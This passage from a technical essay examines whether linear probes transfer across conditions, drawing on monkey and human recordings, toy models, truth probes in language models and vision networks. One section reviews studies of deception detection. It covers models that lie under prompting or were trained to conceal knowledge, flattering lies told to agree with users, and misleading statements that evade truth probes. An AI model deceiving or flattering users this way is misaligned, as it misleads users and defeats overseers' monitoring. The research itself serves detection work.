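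On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, transfer for context fell by 7 to 11 percentage points, a significant drop in every area. Ordinary decoding fell by 5 to 7 points, which was not significant, but its standard errors were about three times as large. Bernardi and colleagues treat this difference as evidence that the geometry in particular relates to behavior, but the data are compatible with both measures having fallen equally.

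They also trained an artificial network, where the meaningful variables are known in advance. It had two hidden layers of 100 units and learned to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as small (up to 4) or large. In the second hidden layer, a linear decoder could read all 35 groupings of the digits, with a shattering dimensionality of 0.96. Only parity and size transferred significantly better than in the random model. Someone relying on held-out accuracy alone would have concluded that the network also represented the other 33 groupings as variables, although its task didn't require them.

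Bernardi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train networks on a simulated version of the monkeys' task. The results varied between runs, but in many of them a decoder for context transferred to new conditions in the last layer, although context was not explicit in either the input or the output.

### Later recordings and wide random networks

Transfer below chance is also informative. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) compared two simulated populations of neurons that responded to an object's color and shape. In one, each neuron responded to a random mixture of color, shape and their XOR. A decoder could read all three, but all three transferred at chance. In the other, neurons responded strongly only to the XOR. The XOR transferred perfectly, but color and shape transferred below chance. The two-property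 model predicts this below-chance transfer. With $s_a = 0$ and $s_x = 2$, a probe trained where $b = 1$ is 97.7% accurate there and 2.3% accurate where $b = -1$.

Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 neurons in two macaques as the animals learned that the XOR of color and shape predicted a reward. Early in training, a decoder could read color, shape and the XOR. With learning, shattering dimensionality fell, and so did accuracy on color and shape, but accuracy on the XOR did not. When the animals later met new stimuli under the same rule, activity for the new and familiar stimuli lined up along a shared axis. For these animals, the XOR had become the variable with its own direction. This is consistent with the algebra, since $b = a \times ab$ means we could equally call $a$ and $ab$ the basic properties and $b$ their XOR. A transfer test can show which of these variables has a shared direction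 without our first deciding which are basic.

Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) also applied this measure to recordings from people. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze*, they recorded 726 hippocampal neurons while 21 participants steered an avatar to chase fleeing prey on a screen. Decoders trained to read one agent's position, such as the avatar's, transferred to other agents, even though the activity patterns for different agents lay in mostly separate subspaces. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (fully aligned), the subspaces for the avatar and the prey being chased scored 0.15. Transfer evidently doesn't require two codes to occupy the same subspace.

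Chericoni and colleagues also fitted a linear map from one agent's activity patterns to another's. For the chased prey and a second prey that the participant ignored, the map had an $R^2$ of 0.85 on held-out data, although the alignment of their subspaces was only 0.13. A good fitted map is much weaker evidence of a shared direction than transfer is. If one agent's patterns were the other's rotated by 90 degrees, a linear map could fit them perfectly, but a probe trained on one agent and applied unchanged to the other would perform at chance.

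Transfer can also become easy in very wide artificial networks. Kutluozen and colleagues tested probes outside their training distribution in a two-variable simulation. At small and moderate widths, probes on untrained networks transferred worse than probes on trained ones. At large widths they transferred nearly as well, even though the untrained networks still bent the two variables into a curved surface. A likely reason is that a readout from enough random features approximates a smooth variable so well that it stays accurate somewhat beyond the region it was fitted to. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat transfer as a necessary condition for their linear world model, so a failure to transfer counts against the model but success doesn't establish it. An untrained network of the same width is thus as useful a baseline for transfer as it is for held-out accuracy.

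### Failures with a fixed direction and successes without one

The toy layer with English and French reviews shows that one successful transfer isn't enough to establish a fixed direction. The probe trained on English reviews classifies every French review correctly, although sentiment has a different effect in each language. If we train a difference-of-means probe on the French reviews instead, the weights are (2, 3) and the threshold is 20.5. The English reviews score between 5 and 15, so the probe classifies them all as unfavorable and is right half the time. Bernardi and colleagues average over all choices of training conditions, which guards against reporting only the transfer that works.

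A variable with a perfect linear encoding can also fail the test. Suppose an unfavorable English review is at the origin, a favorable review always adds $v = (2, 0)$, and French always adds $u = (2, 2)$. The English-trained probe has weights (2, 0) and a threshold of 2. An unfavorable French review scores 4, so the probe calls every French review favorable. The four conditions form a parallelogram, so the parallelism score is at its maximum, but the effect of language isn't perpendicular to the effect of sentiment, and it pushes all the French scores past the threshold. Bernardi and colleagues list this among the reasons that high parallelism doesn't guarantee transfer. Another is that a variable may keep its direction but have a much smaller effect in the new condition. If its salience drops from 2 to 0.5 while the noise stays at 1, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 69.1%.

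In the parallelogram example, subtracting each language's average activation before applying the probe removes all of its errors. In the toy layer, the same correction only raises the French-trained probe's score on the six English reviews from three correct to four, and even the best possible threshold gets only five right. Comparing results with and without the correction can therefore help distinguish a shifted threshold from a changed direction.

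But a probe with a correction for each condition passes an easier test. Using it requires knowing which condition a new example belongs to and already having other examples from that condition. The correction also assumes that the classes are equally common. If 90% of the new examples are favorable, their average lies close to the favorable class, and subtracting it moves the threshold there. When the class averages are two standard deviations of noise on either side of the right threshold, this shift lowers accuracy from 97.7% to 69%. Choosing a new threshold from labeled examples avoids the problem but uses the new condition's labels. If the researcher may also reverse the probe's sign, results below chance become results above chance, which hides the pattern that reveals an XOR component. Refitting the weights as well makes the test ordinary decoding again.

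None of these refinements can rule out a correlated variable that transfers equally well. If favorable reviews contain more exclamation marks in both languages, a probe that detects only exclamation marks will work in both. In the model, suppose a variable $c$ with its own direction equals $a$ throughout the training data. If $c$ also equals $a$ in the new condition, a probe can reach 98.7% in both conditions even though $a$ itself has no effect on the activations. Transfer exposes $c$ only if $c$ no longer always matches $a$ in the new condition. If the two are unrelated there, with $s_a = 1$ and $s_c = 2$, accuracy falls to 54%. The probe is still 98.7% accurate on examples where $c$ agrees with $a$, but only 9% accurate where it doesn't. An XOR component would instead reduce accuracy equally on both kinds of example.

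## How probes for truth and deception transfer in language models

Researchers have tested transfer most often on truth probes, which predict from a model's activations whether a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" is true. Many of them hope to build a lie detector, which has to work on topics, wordings and situations that nobody has labeled, so high held-out accuracy isn't enough. In new conditions, the probes' results range from perfect accuracy to almost perfectly inverted predictions.

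A probe's success or failure to transfer can have several explanations. A model may have one encoding of truth for all conditions, several that overlap, or several unrelated ones. A probe may also transfer only because two data sets share a surface cue, or fail to transfer because it is a poor readout of a good encoding.

### Statements containing "not"

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as animals and inventions. They trained small neural networks as probes on a model's activations for five topics and tested them on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, using three late layers of LLaMA-30B and adding 10,000 statements about capitals. The probes were 69 to 97% accurate on topics left out of training. They then tested the probes on negated statements about scientific facts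 and companies, about half of which were true.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts, with negated company statements in training | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated company statements | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated company statements, with negated facts in training | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

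An accuracy of 37%, when a probe that had stopped working would be right about half the time, means that the probe relies on something whose relation to truth reverses when "not" appears. An obvious candidate is whether the things in the statement are associated. Paris and France are, so "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false. This association is the XOR of truth and negation, and under the two-property model, accuracy below chance suggests that it is more salient than truth.

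Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes were probably not finding a representation of truth, because adding negated statements to the training set helped so little. But the training set had only 550 negated company statements alongside more than 16,000 affirmative ones. A probe that relied entirely on association could still fit about 97% of this data, so the small share of negated statements explains the result equally well. The probes were also multilayer networks, so the results are less direct evidence about linear encoding.

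### From comparing numbers to translating Spanish

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave a statement and its opposite equal weight in training. They wrote sets of simple statements, using a different template for each set: 1,496 on the locations of cities, 354 on the meanings of Spanish words, and 1,980 saying that one number is larger or smaller than another. They also negated the city and Spanish statements. They trained linear probes on LLaMA-2 activations at the final punctuation mark, using one or two sets, and tested the probes on the others.

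Probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations in both the 13-billion and the 70-billion-parameter model. Garg's baseline showed that wording alone can reveal whether a number comparison is true, but such a cue can't explain the transfer, because a rule about numerals doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary.

Probes could transfer to the Spanish statements by tracking plausibility instead of truth. On these statements, truth has a correlation of 0.95 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. Marks and Tegmark tested this explanation by training probes on ordinary passages that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes were also accurate on the Spanish translations, so high accuracy there doesn't show which property a probe tracks. The negated translations are a better test because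 their correlation is −0.89, and the plausibility probes did worse than chance on some sets of this kind. Adding negated city statements to the affirmative ones in training improved transfer mainly to the negated translations, a gain that a probe relying on plausibility could not have made.

Marks and Tegmark also plotted how true and false statements separate across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B. At layer 6, the direction from false to true for affirmative city statements was roughly opposite to the direction for negated ones. The two were roughly perpendicular at layer 11 and aligned by layer 15. The cosine formula in the two-property model gives the same progression, from −1 through 0 toward 1, as truth becomes more salient relative to association.

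Plots of the main axes of variation can understate what two conditions share. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons. Yet a probe trained on both sets transferred to Spanish, because joint training cancels the component that reverses between the sets and keeps a less salient component that has the same direction in both.

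Marks and Tegmark centered the activations and used probes without an offset, which makes the transfer test easier because centering corrects for a shifted average. Their statements were also all uncontroversial, so, as they acknowledge, the probes might detect what people commonly believe rather than what is true.

### A general direction and one that reverses

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that true and false statements separate within a plane. Write $\tau = 1$ for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p = 1$ for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from noise and the topic, the activations are then

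$$h = m + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P ,$$

where $m$ is an average, $t_G$ a general truth direction and $t_P$ a direction whose effect reverses with negation. Affirmative statements separate along $t_G + t_P$ and negated ones along $t_G - t_P$. This is the model with two properties again, with truth and negation as the properties. Bürger and colleagues found the pattern in Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B.

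They built a classifier that estimates the general direction separately from the direction that reverses. It was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95 ± 2% accurate on 52 more realistic scenarios in which a model had lied. On those scenarios, logistic regression reached 79 ± 8% and contrast-consistent search 73 ± 12%. All three methods read activations from the same model, so the 16-point gap between the new classifier and logistic regression is good evidence that a standard probe can fail even where a better readout exists.

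Strictly, truth has no linear encoding in this model unless $t_P$ is zero, because the effect of truth depends on negation. But if we treat association, $\tau p$, as a separate variable, then truth and association each have a fixed direction. This choice is more natural here than it was for the XOR of "Alice" and "not", since information about which words belong together is often useful for predicting text.

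The general direction $t_G$ might still be a sum of other features, some of which would reverse in, say, French text. A commenter raised this possibility in a forum discussion of *Truth is Universal*, and one of the researchers replied that they couldn't rule it out. The direction had transferred to new topics, statement types and final punctuation, but nobody can test every change of distribution.

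A probe can find either of the two directions, depending on the layer it is trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements at every layer. Held-out AUROC was nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. On negated versions of the statements, AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and high in the middle layers. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe separates true from false statements perfectly but with the labels reversed. Held-out performance is therefore no basis for choosing a middle layer over layer 4, even though the probes detect different things.

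### Correct answers on different tasks

A harder test is whether a probe can predict whether a model's own answer to a question is correct. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi-4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B on seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. In the last layer of Qwen, probes transferred among the general-knowledge sets but poorly to and from biology and mathematics.

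Probes trained on six sets still performed poorly on the seventh. At their default threshold, they accepted on average 52% of the correct answers in the new set and 34% of the incorrect ones, a balanced accuracy of 59%. A misplaced threshold may explain some of the errors, but AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also fell substantially. A more flexible probe, with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing among them, did no better.

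Azizian and colleagues attribute the transfer failures to the angles between the probes. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, while the most closely aligned pair, with a cosine above 0.7, transferred well. They conclude that models have several irreconcilable geometries of truth, but the cosines are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Random vectors in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017, so 0.3 would be a considerable overlap, though less remarkable if the activations vary mainly in a few directions. A cosine of 1 is also an unrealistic standard, since Gao and colleagues got median cosines of only 0.81 to 0.90 when they refitted a probe on most of the same data.

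A probe's weights also depend on the noise in its training data, so two probes can be nearly perpendicular even when the encoding is identical. Suppose that in two tasks a correct answer adds $v = (1, 1)$ to the activations and an incorrect one subtracts it. In task A, the noise has standard deviation 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. In task B, these are swapped. The best probe divides the signal in each coordinate by the variance of the noise there, which gives weights proportional to (1, 100) for A and (100, 1) for B, with a cosine of 0.02 between them. The probe from A is almost always right on A but only 84% accurate on B. A difference-of-means probe points along (1, 1) in both tasks and is 97.7% accurate on both.

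In their most direct test, Azizian and colleagues fitted a probe to the target task but restricted its weights to combinations of the six other probes' weights. It did worse than an unrestricted probe. The example shows that this can happen even when the encoding is shared, since restricting B's probe to multiples of A's weights would leave it at 84%. Comparing the differences between class averages, as the parallelism score does, would test for a shared encoding more directly.

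Another of their results does not support their conclusion that the directions are nearly orthogonal. Adding up the weights of all seven probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven sets, and they argue that overlapping directions would have interfered. But if the seven probes were identical, their sum would point in the same direction as each of them and would also work well.

The failure after training on six tasks is stronger evidence against a shared encoding, because a varied mix should teach a probe to ignore features specific to one task. The tasks may also have no single variable in common. A model can get a question about a minor historical figure wrong because it lacks the fact, and an arithmetic question wrong because it made a calculation error. A probe that detects obscure subjects could predict the first kind of error but not the second. Marks and Tegmark explicitly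 excluded correct question-answering from their definition of truth, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

Probes trained on other data sometimes outperform probes trained on the target task. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. Probes trained on simple factual statements generally had a higher AUROC there than probes trained on 70% of the MMLU data. The MMLU-trained probes were therefore poor at extracting information that was available in the activations.

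*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* found that changing the style of medical text left the direction largely intact, whereas negation and a change of corpus broke transfer. Changing the corpus did more damage than changing the specialty, even between two collections of exam questions, so transfer doesn't simply decline as the subject changes. Collections can also differ in format, difficulty and how their writers construct wrong answers, and comparing whole collections can't show which difference matters.

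Probes can also transfer in only one direction. The same study cites a 2026 result by Obeso and colleagues, in which probes trained on long answers transferred to short ones but not the reverse. Cosine similarity between two probes is symmetric, so it can't explain this difference.

### Lies, flattery and a dishonest persona

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained logistic regression probes on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. For example, the probe trained on definitional statements reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones.

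The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the honest controls, the user suggested the model's original answer, so the model agreed with the user in both cases and a probe couldn't detect the lie from agreement alone. In the second, a prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because such statements went against the user's expectation. A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have some truth directions that are more general than others, and that probes trained on a single kind of truth often miss the general ones.

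The joint probe can do well on both ordinary data and data with the dishonest persona only if the effect of truth on the activations depends on the prompt. If truth added the same vector with and without the persona, any linear probe that ranked true statements above false ones on ordinary data would do the same under the persona, where the labels are reversed. If the noise were also the same, the probe's AUROCs on the two data sets would add up to 1, so it could not do well on both. The joint probe may be reading a variable such as honesty relative to what the user expects, or a by-product like the XORs that Marks found. Because it was also trained on persona data, its high accuracy there is ordinary held-out accuracy and not evidence of transfer to a new condition.

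The single-source results fit neither interpretation well. A probe trained on ordinary statements and tested on the persona data should have an AUROC near 0 if it still tracked factual truth, and near 1 if it tracked honesty. The observed AUROC was about 0.55. A probe trained on the persona data and tested on ordinary statements had an AUROC of about 0.28, which suggests a partial reversal.

Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly from a modified cosine between two probes' weights,

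$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In the example with tasks A and B, it is 0.71 on B's data, where the ordinary cosine is 0.02. It is better because it ignores directions in which the activations hardly vary, and it can differ between the two directions of transfer because $\Sigma$ comes from the test set.

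But the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the probe trained on the target is nearly perfect on that data, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with it must also do well. The correlation is therefore mostly another measure of how well a probe transfers, and we can't use it to explain why.

Comparing a model before and after chat training is more informative. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth (all but ethical) detected flattering lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A surface cue in the text should be about equally useful in both versions, so the drop suggests that training changed the activations. In Qwen models, the same pattern appeared only with a much stronger penalty.

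A perfect transfer score can be less informative than a middling one. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest and false answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to questions about 12 facts from one domain (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. AUROC was 1.000 for every pair of domains. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the surface structure of lying answers. If the model phrases its lies differently from its honest answers, that cue will transfer perfectly between topics. Training a probe on only the words of the answers and testing it on the other domains would check this.

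Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did You Lie*, compared lies that a prompt induces with lies that researchers have trained into models. One of their detectors was a linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025, which Ying and colleagues describe as logistic regression on all tokens of factual claims. Cooney and colleagues also tested a new probe, which reads activations after the researchers ask the model whether it lied, and a classifier that uses the model's output probabilities. On prompted lies, these three detectors had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. On 13 versions of Qwen models trained to conceal something, the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell to 0.52 and the new probe to 0.65. Ying and colleagues found that both their own probes and those from earlier work missed flattering lies.

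One group of these models used knowledge of the user's gender while denying that they had it. Cooney and colleagues also produced this behavior by prompting alone. The older probe failed on both versions, so this kind of lie was enough to make it fail without the additional training. The new probe worked on the prompted version but failed on the trained one, so the additional training caused its failure. That training may have moved the encoding to another direction or weakened it. Retraining the probe on labeled lies from the altered models would help distinguish these two possibilities.

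A deception detector may also need to track something other than truth. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive by making misleading statements that aren't false. Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly would miss this kind of deception.

### Comparisons that separate the explanations

Retraining a probe on the target condition shows whether the property is readable there, but nearly all the explanations predict that it will be, so three other comparisons are more informative. The table shows what each explanation predicts for conditions A and B, and for a third condition, C, that is not used in training.

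| Explanation | Probe trained on A and B, tested on C | Differences between class averages | Text-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared encoding, with a poor probe for A alone | Works | Nearly parallel | Transfers badly |
| Overlapping encodings | Works if C has the shared part | Partly aligned | Transfers badly |
| Separate encodings | Fails | Unrelated | Transfers badly |
| Surface cue common to the data sets | Works only while the cue holds | Often nearly parallel | Transfers well |

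These are tendencies, because a small sample or a shifted threshold can make any of the comparisons misleading. The surface-cue row also applies only if the text-only probe can detect the cue. Word counts don't capture plausibility, for example, so testing for it requires either a language model's probabilities or data in which plausibility and truth differ, such as the negated translations.

Partial transfer supports a claim about the conditions in which the probe worked. In the middle layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the evidence suggests that number comparisons and Spanish translations share a component that plausibility doesn't explain. It doesn't support a direction for truth in general, much less one for honesty. To separate truth from common belief, a researcher could train a probe on uncontroversial statements, half of them negated, and test it on false statements that most people believe.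 For honesty, a researcher could test the joint probe by Ying and colleagues on a persona absent from its training, such as a character who sincerely holds mistaken beliefs. That character's false statements would be honest, so a probe for honesty and a probe for factual truth would give opposite answers.

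## How much of the activations' variance the variable explains

A linear probe ignores everything in the activations that its weighted sum leaves out. A researcher can measure how much that is by predicting the activations from the variable. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar introduced this test in *Reverse Predictivity* (2025) to compare image-recognition networks with the brain. Good networks predict about half of the variance in the responses of neurons in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects. In the reverse direction, the neurons' responses failed to predict many of the networks' units. Neurons from two monkeys, by contrast, predicted each other about equally well in both directions. The main test used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026).

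Kutluozen and colleagues apply the same idea to probes, with a chosen set of variables in place of the neurons.

### A decomposition that always exists

Their "linear world model" is a layer whose activations satisfy

$$h = W\tilde z + \mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \tilde z^\top] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2 \le \sigma^2 \lVert W\rVert_F^2 .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, $\varepsilon$ is the remainder, and $\tilde z$ contains the variables, transformed to be uncorrelated and have variance 1. The variables account for a variance of $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $W$, so $\sigma^2$ limits how large the remainder can be relative to the part that is linear in the variables.

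For any activations, choosing $W$ and $\mu$ to minimize the average squared remainder satisfies the first two conditions. If the remainder were still correlated with one of the variables, a small change to $W$ would reduce that average further, so no correlation is left at the minimum. This is true of a trained network, a random network or raw pixels, so only the limit on the remainder's size distinguishes one layer from another.

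A remainder that is uncorrelated with a variable can still depend on it. If $z$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, then $z^2$ is uncorrelated with $z$ but completely determined by it. The same is true of products. Take one review of each kind from the toy layer: English ones at (1, 1) and (3, 1), French ones at (1, 4) and (3, 7). With $a = 1$ for favorable and $b = 1$ for French, and −1 otherwise,

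$$h = (2,\ 3.25) + a\,(1,\ 0.75) + b\,(0,\ 2.25) + ab\,(0,\ 0.75).$$

If the four kinds are equally common, sentiment and language together explain 92% of the variance. The product $ab$ explains the other 8%, and because of it, sentiment has no fixed direction.

A variable can be linearly encoded even when most of the activations' variance is unexplained. Suppose a favorable review always adds (2, 0) to the activations and a review in French always adds (20, 20). Sentiment then has a perfect linear encoding but explains only 0.5% of the variance. If language isn't among the chosen variables, the other 99.5% is unexplained. To judge a linear encoding, we need to know what the unexplained variance depends on as well as how large it is.

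### Reverse R², its ceiling and spectral concentration

Reverse prediction reports the share of the activations' variance that the chosen variables explain linearly:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - W\tilde z - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \mathbb{E}h\rVert^2}.$$

This score equals $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ for the smallest possible $\sigma^2$. A score of 0.8 means the remainder has a quarter as much variance as the linear part. The definition sets no threshold for $\sigma^2$, so being a linear world model is a matter of degree.

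The forward score, the ordinary probe's $R^2$, can be perfect while the reverse score is tiny. Suppose a layer has 100 coordinates, each with variance 1. Two of them are the two variables, and the other 98 are uncorrelated with those two. A linear probe recovers both variables exactly, but they linearly explain only 2% of the layer's variance. Both scores are the same whether the other 98 coordinates are nonlinear functions of the two variables, in which case the variables have no linear encoding, or carry unrelated information, in which case both variables have a perfect one.

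Even an ideal encoding can score only as high as the layer's geometry allows. Predictions from $r$ linearly independent variables lie in a subspace of at most $r$ dimensions, and no such subspace holds more variance than the first $r$ principal components. With $\lambda_i$ for the variance along the $i$-th component, the ceiling is

$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} \le C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}.$$

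In the layer with 100 coordinates of equal variance, two variables can explain at most 0.02 of the activations' variance, and these two explain that much. Dividing the reverse score by the maximum possible score gives the variance the variables explain as a fraction of the most they could explain.

Spectral concentration measures whether the leading components themselves follow the variables. Kutluozen and colleagues keep the first $m$ components, rescale each to variance 1, and compute the reverse score, which is the average share of a component's variance that a linear function of the variables explains. The spectral concentration is this score at $m = r$. At larger $m$ the score falls for any network with some remainder, because even tiny leftover components are scaled up to variance 1. For an exact linear world model of three variables with a little noise added, the score is above 0.95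 at $m = 3$ and below 0.30 at $m = 64$.

### A simulation with only two variables

Kutluozen and colleagues first tested these measures in a setting where only the variables could affect the activations. They drew two numbers uniformly between −1 and 1, passed them through 256 frozen random cosines, and fed the result to a small ReLU network. They left some networks untrained and trained others to output the two numbers through a linear readout, with or without weight decay (a penalty that shrinks all the weights during training).

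About 100 untrained units were enough for an accurate probe, but the untrained network's reverse score leveled off near 0.2 as the width grew. At width 1,024, all the networks had a forward $R^2$ of 1.000, while the reverse score was 0.99 after training with weight decay and 0.78 after training without it.

In the network trained with weight decay, the first two components explained 99.6% of the variance, compared with only about 25% in the untrained network. The trained network's activations lay almost exactly on a plane, even though the network was not linear overall. Different inputs switched on nearly 2,000 different combinations of its ReLU units.

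Kutluozen and colleagues expected the untrained network's reverse score to approach zero as it grew wider, and attribute the plateau at 0.2 to finite width. But random features have a plateau even at infinite width. Their inner products converge to a kernel $k$, so the reverse score converges to

$$\frac{\sum_j \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde z_j(x)\,k(x,x')\,\tilde z_j(x')\big]}{\mathbb{E}[k(x,x)] - \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]},$$

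where $x$ and $x'$ are independent inputs. The width doesn't appear in this formula. For infinitely many cosines of the kind in the simulation, it comes to about 0.21, and for the 256 that Kutluozen and colleagues drew, the share was 0.25. A wide random network therefore has a low reverse score only if its kernel and its inputs make it so.

The ceiling and spectral concentration also distinguish the networks less well here than the raw score does. The untrained network's raw score of 0.2 is about four fifths of its ceiling of 0.25. Its spectral concentration rose from 0.16 at width 4 to 0.71 at width 1,024, while both trained networks stayed close to 1.

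### Why weight decay changed the score

Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay discourages networks from storing a variable along a low-variance direction, because reading it from there takes large weights. Research on neural regression collapse suggests that weight decay may also remove variance in other directions. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict between one and three numbers, such as a car's speed and steering angle. With even slight weight decay, the last layer's activations collapsed onto as many principal components as there were numbers to predict, which did not happen without weight decay.

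A simplified model, which treats the activations as free variables, explains the difference. Let the columns of $H$ be the activations for all the training examples, $Y$ the targets, and $U$ the readout. Without a penalty, every solution of the form

$$H = U^{+}Y + (I - U^{+}U)Z$$

fits the targets perfectly, where $U^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $U$ and $Z$ is arbitrary. The second term is invisible to the readout. As *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) sets out, it can occupy all the dimensions that the readout doesn't use, which would be 1,022 of 1,024 in the simulation. A penalty on the size of $H$ removes this term, because it adds variance without improving the fit.

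*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) found the same collapse in layers below the last. On the driving task, networks with too little weight decay still had low training and test error but did not collapse. The reverse score can therefore differ a lot between networks that predict the variables equally well.

This mechanism depends on training the network to output only the chosen variables. A general-purpose model has to make many other predictions, so weight decay would not remove the variance used for those predictions. The model's reverse score for any small set of variables should therefore be well below 1.

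### Cartoon scenes in two styles

To test real networks, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 20,000 cartoon scenes, half in an underwater style and half in a Western style. Each scene shows four people and two animals, and 12 numbers specify their positions. They probed DINOv3-B/16, an image model of width 768 trained on unlabeled pictures.

The forward $R^2$ for the positions was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for an untrained copy. Much of this gap came from the penalty. Untrained networks' activations had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so a fixed penalty restricted their probes more. With a tuned penalty, the trained network reached 0.91 and the untrained copy 0.66. The reverse scores were 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the untrained one, and tuning the penalty hardly changed them. In the underwater scenes, the trained network's score was 35% of its ceiling, compared with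 5% for the untrained network. Spectral concentration over both styles was 0.26 for the trained network and 0.03 for the untrained one.

A reverse score of 0.18 means that a linear function of position explains 18% of the activations' variance. The unexplained variance is about 4.6 times as large. Training increased the share that position explains about tenfold, but it remained well under half.

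A probe for the positions also transferred partly between the two styles. Kutluozen and colleagues subtracted each style's average activation and measured the correlation between predicted and true positions. When the probe used the average over all image patches, the correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for the trained network, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. The gap between the networks did not shrink, which they regard as their strongest evidence of learned structure, but this doesn't show that the readout transferred intact. In a stricter test with the network's summary vector, they rescaled the predictions using half of the scenes in the new style. The trained network's $R^2$ was still only 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.02 or less for the untrained network.

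The other five vision transformers tested on these scenes also had higher reverse scores than their untrained copies. Training improved transfer between styles less consistently. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the cross-style correlation was 0.34 with training and 0.31 without. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model had a higher forward $R^2$ than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse score (0.17 against 0.26). The 12 positions can therefore be decoded more accurately from one model than from another while explaining less of its activations' variance, perhaps because a larger model represents more properties besides those positions.

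### Where untrained networks and pixels score higher

The ordering between trained and untrained networks reverses on some simpler images. The table gives results for DINOv3-B/16 and for raw pixels, after shrinking each image to 32 by 32. Each image in dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D shows one object, with variables such as position, size and color. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes.

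| Images | Forward $R^2$, trained | Forward, untrained | Forward, pixels | Reverse $R^2$, trained | Reverse, untrained | Reverse, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon scenes | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.995 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.07 | – | 0.17 | 0.07 | – |
| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.998 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

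When a single object sits on a plain background, its position, size and color account for much of the variation in the pixels. An untrained network that preserves this variation therefore gets a high reverse score. On 3D Shapes, the pixels themselves score 0.84.

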